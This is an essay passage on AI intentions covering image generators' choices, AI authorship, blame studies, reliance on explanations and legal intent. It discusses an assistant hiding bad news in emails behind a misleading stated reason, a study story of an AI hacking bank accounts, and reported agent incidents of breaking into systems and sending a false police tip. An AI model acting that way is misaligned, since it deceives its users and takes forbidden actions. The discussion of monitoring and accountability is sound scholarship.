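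False alarms would still be a problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 emails and deliberately hides bad news in 100 of them. A monitor that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be right. The manager could reasonably check a flagged email for missing news before sending it, but she would need more evidence, such as new drafts written under different guarantees, before concluding that the model had meant to hide something.

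## Intentions behind generated images and artworks

Suppose a book designer asks a chatbot for a cover picture of a lonely lighthouse in a storm. The lighthouse in the picture has a bright red door, and she asks why. The chatbot replies that the red suggests warmth in a cold place.

Unlike the model that explained the status email it had written, the chatbot may not have drawn the lighthouse. Many image generators are separate programs that take a prompt and return only a picture, so they can't state a reason. A chatbot that uses one writes a prompt and gets a picture back, as ChatGPT did with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023. If the chatbot's prompt asked for a red door to suggest warmth, its explanation could be faithful. If the prompt said only "a lonely lighthouse on a rock in a storm", the colour came from the generator, and the chatbot is interpreting the picture as any viewer might. The designer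 can find out which happened by reading the prompt.

Other models use a single network to produce both text and images, as GPT-4o has since OpenAI added image generation to it in 2025. The activations that led to the red door may still be available when such a model explains its choice, though it may not use them. Researchers could compare its explanations with those of a second model that saw only the request and the picture, as in the earlier tests of privileged access.

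### What explanation methods show about a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. At each step, attention scores how well each region of the picture matches each word of the prompt, then turns the scores into weights. If s(i, j) is the score for region i and word j, then

weight of word j in region i = exp(s(i, j)) / sum of exp(s(i, k)) over all words k

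Suppose the scores in the region of the door are 3 for "lighthouse", 1 for "lonely" and 0 for "storm". The weights are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Researchers can average these weights over all steps to make a heat map for each word, and the map for "lighthouse" would be bright at the door.

The weights add up to 1 in every region, even where the prompt has little influence, so it is safer to change the prompt and compare the pictures. This is easier with pictures than with emails, because a generator given the same starting noise and settings will normally produce the same picture again. If the designer removed "lonely", kept the noise the same and got a grey door, then the word helped make the original door red.

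That is a cause of the red door, but it does not yet show a purpose. Painters whose work was in the training data may often have put one bright spot in a bleak scene for contrast, and the generator could reproduce the habit without aiming at contrast. The designer could test for the aim by guaranteeing contrast in another way, as in the earlier experiments on behaviour. She could add a bright yellow boat to the prompt and see whether the door stops being red. Even if it does, a learned pattern could still explain the result, because bleak paintings with a bright boat may seldom have had a bright door as well.

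The order in which the picture forms doesn't establish whether the model had an intention either. Diffusion models tend to fix the broad layout in the early steps and the details later, which looks like choosing a composition and then carrying it out. But the starting noise determines much of that layout. The early layout is also an unfinished version of the picture, whereas the "rabbit" feature represented a word that the model had not yet begun to write.

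### The argument that models author no art

Many philosophers accept that people can make art with image generators, but almost all deny that current models are artists themselves. Williams, Rajcic and colleagues, in *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, examine a central argument for this denial:

1. Authoring a work of art is an essentially intentional process.
2. Current AI models lack intentions.
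3. Therefore, current AI models don't author works of art.

Arguments for the first premise often use cases of luck. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) discusses an example by the philosopher Berys Gaut, in which someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints, which happen to form a beautiful and original painting on a canvas. Gaut says this person has not been creative. Other philosophers add that calling someone creative praises them, and that people don't deserve praise for what they aren't responsible for.

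Pearson and colleagues interpret the example differently. They think creativity is an ability to produce things that are new, valuable and surprising, and that an intention is good evidence of that ability but not necessary for it. The person in the studio lacks the ability, since knocking the paints over again would probably just make a mess. An image generator can repeatedly produce good pictures that fit what people ask for.

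They also argue that a theory of creativity should fit the way people talk, and they report that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017. This evidence is weak, as they partly concede, because some of those books may deny that AI is creative, and "creative AI" can simply mean software for creative work. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that, when asked directly, most of the public and most practitioners said that AI models could neither be creative nor make art.

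I think the account of ability handles the spilled paint well, but it doesn't help the designer, because a generator could fully have the ability and still have had no reason for the red door.

#### Whether models lack the intentions

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) defends the second premise for language models on the grounds that they sample their text from a probability distribution, which repeats the redescription fallacy. The paper adds that giving an agent an inner monologue doesn't help, because a language model writes the monologue too. But people also write their own plans, and the test for intention is whether the plan then guides the work.

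*Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* (2019) argues instead that art software never forms the intention to make art, because it has no choice but to generate, whereas a human artist can decide not to make art. This seems right about many image generators. But the lack of choice bears on why there is a picture at all, and doesn't rule out an intention behind a detail such as the door the designer asked about. A court painter who dares not refuse a commission can still intend the king's face to be in shadow.

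Katherine Thomson-Jones and Alice Helliwell disagree about how much agency creativity requires. Thomson-Jones (2026) argues in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence* that following rules is compatible with creativity only in an agent, and that the rules of generative AI can model some functions of agency but can't produce agency itself. In *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, Helliwell (2025) replies to arguments of this type that the reasons for thinking creativity involves agency don't require intentional action, only a minimal kind of goal-directedness. If so, moving the coin in a video game is the right sort of test for an artist as well.

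Williams and colleagues go further and argue against the second premise. They distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have proposed as necessary for authorship, and argue from empirical evidence that all three may arise in at least some generative models. They conclude that if models can't be authors, the reason is probably not a lack of intentions.

The words "at least some" are important. The best evidence comes from language models, and the example closest to art is the "rabbit" couplet. The couplet is evidence of, at most, an intention about one feature of a poem. It provides little evidence of an intention to make art, and none of any intention in a diffusion model, which works differently.

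### The person who prompts and selects

The best alternative is that the intention behind a generated picture belongs to the person who requested and chose it. *AI as artist* concludes that the user is the moral author in most cases, because current systems have no intentions backed by reasoning about values. *Art in the Time of AI* also treats pictures from Midjourney and DALL-E as expressions of human intentions.

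Art history offers good precedents for AI pictures. An article on the website Aesthetics for Birds compares them, including the one that won Jason Allen a prize at the Colorado State Fair, to collages and readymades. Marcel Duchamp made *Fountain* by choosing a factory-made urinal, putting it on a podium, signing it and giving it a title. Photographers also choose when they take hundreds of shots and keep one, as they may do.

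Suppose the designer generated 40 pictures of lighthouses, 6 of them with red doors, and picked one of the 6 because the red caught her eye. Her choice explains why a lighthouse with a red door is on the cover, and it gives the red a purpose. It doesn't explain why the generator made the door red, just as Duchamp's intentions don't explain the curve of the urinal. If she never noticed the door, she had no intention about its color, although she is still responsible for the cover. She can check her motive by asking whether she would have picked the same picture with a green door.

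This account seems right for most pictures that people make with some care, but it gets weaker as the person does less. Someone who types "something beautiful" and takes the first result has intended very little about it. An agent can now write the prompt, generate 40 pictures and select one itself. If selecting made the designer an artist, it is hard to see why the agent's selecting should count for nothing. *AI as artist* answers that the agent doesn't reason from values, but this answer gives up the comparison with Duchamp and depends instead on what happens inside the chooser.

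A machine can also supply the idea. *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) describes a hypothetical "intent machine", a simple program that produces instructions such as "portray ominous landscape" for people or other programs to carry out. The instruction would settle and guide what happens next, which is much of what Bratman requires of an intention. But the only explanation for why the landscape should be ominous would be that the program had picked that word.

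### Programs that explain their own art

Researchers in computational creativity, who build software to write poems, paint or compose, have also taken up that last question. They call the account that comes with a work its framing. *On the Notion of Framing in Computational Creativity* (Charnley, Pease and Colton, 2012) opens with Michael Craig-Martin's *An Oak Tree*, a glass of water on a shelf with a text in which the artist insists that he has turned the glass of water into an oak tree. Without the text, the glass has no creative value. The paper proposes that programs should also produce such accounts, explaining why they made something, what they meant by it and how they did it.

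How a work was made is the easiest question for software to answer, because a program can keep an audit trail of its decisions. A program that evolves pictures over many generations, for example, could list the finished picture's ancestors. But Charnley and colleagues say that framing "need not be factually accurate". They suggest pairing the art program with a story generator that mixes fact and fiction, since human artists also forget, embellish and lie about their work. A reader could then tell fact from fiction only by comparing the story with the audit trail.

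Later researchers have disagreed about this. *Explaining Creative Artifacts* (2020) looks for rationales that help people make sense of a finished work, and calls the system's actual workings irrelevant to that purpose. *Explainable Computational Creativity* (2022) includes revealing the process and keeping a long-term memory of past work among its design principles. The chatbot's remark about warmth would succeed by the 2020 standard, whether or not warmth influenced the door.

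#### Asking "why?" until the answers run out

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, apply a much harsher test, starting with Colton's own program, The Painting Fool. They imagine that it can answer any question but must tell the truth. Asked why it painted a portrait in a certain way, it could say that it had read a newspaper article, which set a simulated mood, which drove its choices. Asked why it read the newspaper, it would have to say that it was told to by its programmer, who wanted it to have an interesting backstory so that it would appear more creative.

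Giving the program preferences only delays the problem. Colton and another colleague had devised a way for software to invent consistent tastes, for instance in colours, but we can still ask why it has those tastes. Built-in curiosity does little more to solve the problem. In the *Curious Whispers* project, robots listened for tunes that were neither too familiar nor too strange, and made their own when the other robots' tunes bored them. Guckelsberger and colleagues object that the tunes had no bearing on the robots' continued existence.

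They think a system owns its goals only if the chain of answers ends with the system itself, and they borrow two necessary conditions from research on living things:

- *Constitutive autonomy.* The system produces and maintains itself as a distinct thing, as a cell does.
- *Adaptivity.* It notices when it is drifting toward the limits of what it can survive, and acts to move away from them.

A bacterium meets these conditions, but none of the art programs they discuss do. A robot that sold pictures to pay for its electricity would meet them only partly, because its designer would have decided that a low battery was bad for it, and the robot wouldn't be producing itself.

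By this standard, any account of aims from The Painting Fool is decorative below the first level, but the first answer may still be faithful. If researchers swapped a cheerful article for a grim one, and both the portrait and the program's explanation changed to match, the explanation would be grounded, regardless of who chose the goal. The designer needs only this first-level explanation to learn about the red door.

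The standard also fits human artists badly. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that people get many of their values from others, and they leave open how a concern with survival could lead to anything like human art. A painter who makes a door red for contrast isn't doing it to stay alive. If contrast can be her real reason without a link to survival, then the lack of such a link can't show that a program's reason is fake.

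### Whether the meaning needs an intention

Literary critics have long disputed whether an author's intention matters to what a work means. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that the author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels took the opposite side in "Against Theory" (1982). They imagined waves leaving marks on a beach that look like a stanza by Wordsworth, and argued that without an author the marks only resemble words.

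On Knapp and Michaels's view, a generated poem means nothing unless someone intended it, while on Wimsatt and Beardsley's view it can have a meaning no one intended. *Texts Without Authors* compares six theories of literary meaning and finds only two promising for AI texts. One bases meaning on conventions, and the other on the intentions a reader would attribute to an imagined author. *Mimesis, Poiesis, and Imagination* (2025), a study of generated pictures of Bible stories, likewise attributes any symbolic depth in the pictures to the observer.

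A work may also express feeling even if its maker has none. Helliwell, in *AI and the Cluster Account of Art*, draws on a theory in which a thing is expressive if it arouses fitting emotions in its audience. An oak tree can be expressive in this sense, so a generated picture could be too. According to *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), listeners can't always tell generated music from human music and have rated the two about equally for emotional communication.

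So the red door can suggest warmth even if nothing in the generator aimed at warmth. In that case, the chatbot's reply may be a good reading of the picture, but it is false as an explanation of why the door is red. Wimsatt and Beardsley made a similar distinction. They considered writing to T. S. Eliot to ask whether a line of his alluded to John Donne, and held that his answer would be biographical and would settle nothing about the poem. The designer's question about the door is also biographical, so even an eloquent reading of the picture can't answer it.

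## How users and courts treat an AI's intentions

Most people who ask a model for its reasons will never see its activations, but they still have to decide how much to rely on what it wrote. If the output causes harm, a court may have to decide who is responsible. Both decisions can depend on what someone intended, and people often attribute intentions to the AI system itself.

### Crediting a model with a mind

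Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Some talk about chatbots as if they had minds is playful, like a reader's talk about what a character in a novel wants, and researchers struggle to distinguish it from sincere belief.

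People can also credit a system with intentions without thinking it is conscious. *The Embodied Hijack* describes a systematic review in which users ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they themselves said had none. Users did this most consistently when the system produced language and responded to what they said. The manager could therefore deny that the model wants anything and still feel that it was hiding the delay from her client.

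Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether attributing mental states to a model affects people's trust in it. These attributions predicted trust in the model's advice, but not in the same way as judgments of its intelligence did. So how intelligent people think a model is doesn't fully explain why they trust it.

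### Who gets the blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system does it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78.4 and the user 45. The effect size was 0.66, meaning the average gap between a participant's two ratings was about two-thirds of the standard deviation of those gaps.

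A second study varied who had decided what, with just over 50 people reading each version.

| Who chose the goal and the means | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 47.4 | 86.7 | 0.96 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 | 0.44 |

Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no difference, so participants seem to have based blame on who chose the means. In the first study, 26% of their explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability and 20% mentioned autonomy. But participants didn't treat the human and the AI alike. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants judged the human to be more of a cause, even when the AI had specified the hacking.

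The status email resembles the middle row, because the manager asked for a short draft and the model chose what to cut. An onlooker might therefore blame the model more than her. However, participants read what the AI had decided in these stories, whereas nobody knows what the model decided when it wrote the email. The model's stated reason, "To keep it brief, as you asked", could also shift the blame to the manager, because it makes the omission sound like her choice, whether or not it is faithful. Carro and Lagnado didn't test explanations of this kind, but adding one to their story would be easy.

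Blaming the AI can cost the victim money. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for accidental harms among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI.

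Suppose a juror assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 30% to the AI and 10% to a victim who lost $100,000. Under a rule that deducts the victim's own share, the victim can recover $90,000 if the AI's share moves to the company, but only $60,000 if it moves to the victim. Some American states bar victims who are at all at fault from recovering anything.

Nguyen and colleagues also taught some jurors rules under which crossing a threshold of fault would eliminate the compensation or make one defendant liable for all of it. Few jurors moved across the threshold. Those who did explained the change with a new argument or factual assumption and didn't mention the rule. This resembles the hint tests on models, in which the model's explanation omits the planted hint, although some jurors may have just reconsidered.

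### What explanations do to reliance

An explanation should help people notice when a model is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether it does, using visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. The AI answered six of the ten puzzles correctly. Twenty people saw its answers with a written explanation, and another twenty saw them with the probability the AI gave each option.

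When the AI was wrong, people who had read an explanation rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. Each person received four wrong answers, so these rates represent 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. Differences across the four groups that had AI help fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The groups also saw output from different systems, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a specialised vision network supplied the probabilities. According to *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the first version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox", but the researchers dropped that title when they revised the paper in August.

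In a smaller experiment, 27 people answered similar puzzles first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation didn't raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence, on a five-point scale, changed little after the answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, and rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

The results were very different for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Among 80 participants, those who read a model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its errors, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities. They also answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for the AI alone. This time the differences were significant. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the results may have changed because readers can check an explanation of a verbal argument against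 the argument itself, while checking a verbal account of a visual pattern takes more work. Differences between the models and their explanations are another possible cause they mention.

Explanations can also do harm when the task is verbal and the readers are trained. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions, for *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They found that explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

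None of these experiments asked a model about its intentions, but explanations of intent are probably among the hardest to check, because the manager can't see from the draft why the model left out the delay. If the results on puzzles carry over, "to keep it brief" would make her more confident in the draft without making her better at spotting its problems.

### Why intent matters in law

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been simply a report on someone's inner state. Courts use it to decide which promises bind people, how much blame a wrongdoer deserves, and when someone owes others extra care. In contract law, they look at outward behaviour. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court held him to the sale because the buyer could reasonably take him seriously.

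Other areas of law depend more on what the person actually had in mind:

- *Fraud.* In the English law of deceit, the victim must show a false statement of fact, made by someone who knew it was false and intended the victim to act on it, and that the victim then did so and lost by it.
- *Discrimination.* Under the US Constitution, a law that harms one racial group more than others is not invalid for that reason alone. The challenger has to show a discriminatory purpose.
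- *Defamation.* In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.
- *Crime.* Most offences require a guilty state of mind as well as a wrongful act, because, as Just Security explains, society mostly reserves punishment for deliberate conduct.

The law can also treat an outcome as intended when nobody aimed at it, which lawyers call oblique intent. Someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it legally intends the passengers' deaths, because they were virtually certain to follow. The counterfactual definition of intention that Ward and colleagues proposed for AI agents would treat those deaths as a side effect. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) tries to cover such cases, because a narrow definition can classify an unacceptable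 outcome as unintended.

Suppose the status email had said that testing was on schedule, and the model wrote this because it was shorter than explaining the delay. A human employee who did the same, knowing the client would almost certainly rely on the statement, could not defend against a claim of deceit by saying they wanted to be brief. The model's stated reason could be entirely faithful without settling the legal question of intent.

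### One false accusation under three approaches

Suppose a blogger asks a chatbot for a profile of her city's mayor. It falsely writes that the mayor was convicted of embezzlement, and she publishes the profile. Because the mayor is a public figure, he or she has to prove actual malice to win a defamation suit, but the chatbot composed the accusation.

#### Looking for a person's state of mind

A court could ask what the developer or the user knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal did something similar in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading software had made deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange's operator argued that the deals were void because the other side had exploited a mistake. The court held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's when he wrote the software, because the program was deterministic, meaning the same input always led to the same output.

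That reasoning is harder to apply to the chatbot. Nobody at the company wrote the sentence about the mayor or knew it would appear, and the blogger believed it. Unless she had ignored signs that it might be false, the mayor would probably fail to prove actual malice against anyone.

A Georgia court reached a similar result in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because there was no evidence that the company had known or suspected the output was false. It also found no negligence, and the journalist hadn't believed the claim.

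#### Applying an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that rules based on intention could shield companies that use AI from liability. They propose that courts ask whether the people who design and use AI systems took reasonable care. In the mayor's case, that covers the developer's choice of training data, filters for harmful claims, testing, and warnings to users. They compare the chatbot to a defective product rather than a careless journalist.

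The blogger has a mind, so the ordinary rules of defamation would apply to her, with adjustments. If she had written her prompt to get damaging claims about the mayor, whether or not they were true, Ayres and Balkin would count that as actual malice. They also think users should take reasonable steps to check what a chatbot says before publishing it.

One objection is that courts require actual malice so that people who make honest mistakes about public figures don't have to fear being sued. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no political liberty to protect and that fear of a lawsuit can't silence it. This is convincing about the program but less so about its developer, who could respond to the risk by making the chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all, including their real criminal convictions.

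#### Defining intent for machines

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, proposes that an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action could cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that, by its own estimate, was less likely to cause it.

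Suppose the result is that readers think the mayor is a criminal. The chatbot could have left the sentence out, it may well be able to infer what readers will conclude, and omitting it would have made that conclusion less likely. The chatbot would therefore meet the definition without any grudge against the mayor. The second half of the last condition makes the definition so broad that a chatbot that accurately reported a real conviction would also count as intending readers to think the mayor is a criminal.

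Actual malice requires knowledge that the claim is false or reckless disregard for its truth. Investigators would have to determine whether the model represented the conviction as doubtful. They could ask it about the mayor's record in twenty new conversations. If it named a different crime each time, it probably had no settled belief, and a court might compare that to making up an accusation. If the developer cooperated, they could also look for signs of uncertainty in the model's activations.

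A finding that the model was reckless would not by itself give the mayor anyone to sue, because a model has no money and can't be a defendant. The court would need another rule that attributes the model's state of mind to a company, much as it attributes an employee's conduct to an employer. Ayres and Balkin offer a simpler way to hold the company liable. The functional definition seems more useful where carelessness is not enough for liability, as in fraud, and where a company could otherwise escape liability by letting software make the false statements.

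### Rules that avoid the question

Recent law has mostly decided who is responsible for an AI system without deciding what the system intended. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable. Colorado's 2026 law covers discrimination claims about important decisions that automated systems have materially influenced. It divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault and assigns none to the system.

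Courts can also treat a chatbot's behaviour as a matter of design. Gervais and Nay discuss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over the death of a teenager who had become attached to a chatbot. They present it as part of courts' shift from treating software as information or a service to analysing AI systems as products with foreseeable uses. Under the product approach, a family doesn't have to show that the chatbot meant any harm.

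Gervais and Nay support this direction. They deny that AI systems are legal persons, but treat this as separate from the question of whose conduct an AI system's actions count as. Under American statutes on electronic contracts, a company can already be bound by a contract that its software made without human review, because the company intended to use the software to make contracts.

This works well for compensation but less well for crimes that require purpose or knowledge, because a company's decision to deploy an agent doesn't show that anyone there wanted or expected the particular act. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws, but some of those laws forbid an act only when done with a certain intent. An engineer designing an agent to avoid fraud, for example, would need a working account of what it means for the agent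 to know that a statement is false.

### What a stated reason could prove

A court might hear that the model said it left out the delay "to keep it brief". How much that proves depends on how often the model gives this reason when it is true and when it is not:

odds after the statement = odds before × (rate when true / rate when false)

Suppose, for illustration, that tests showed the model gives the reason "to keep it brief" in 90% of cases where saving words caused an omission and in 60% of cases where something else did. The ratio is 1.5, so if the odds that saving words was the cause were even, this explanation raises them to 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%. Now suppose the model gives the reason "to avoid upsetting the client" in 20% of cases where that was the cause and 2% where it wasn't. The ratio is 10, so even odds become 10 to 1, or about 91%. An unusual or embarrassing reason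 can therefore be better evidence than a default one, even if the model seldom gives that reason when it is the true cause.

The tests would have to use the same model, similar tasks and the same wording of the question, since models' reports can change with the wording. Without such tests, a court has little reason to give the statement any weight. It also can't rely on the usual safeguards for human witnesses, because the threat of a perjury charge wouldn't deter a model.

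A false stated reason can matter in other ways, whatever produced it. If the manager asks whether the draft leaves out anything important, and sends the email because the model replies that it only trimmed the wording, the reply itself misled her. A court can establish that from the transcript. If the developer knew that its model's explanations were often false but advertised them as reliable, the explanations are also evidence about the developer's conduct.

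Reasoning text that a model wrote before it acted should usually carry more weight than an answer it gives afterwards, but that text may be getting less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release. The paper counts understanding an incident afterwards as part of oversight.

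O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They list incidents from 2026 in which agents broke into outside systems, and one in which Anthropic agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. If a person had sent that tip, investigators would want to know whether the sender believed it. For an agent, the answer might be in its reasoning text or its activations, if somebody kept them. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep.

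The most useful records for the status email would be the exact version of the model, the full prompt with any hidden instructions, the sampling settings and the reasoning text. An expert could use them to rerun the request under changed instructions, as in the earlier tests of the email. Gervais and Nay note that courts usually infer a defendant's intent from circumstances, and no court can replay those circumstances with a human defendant.
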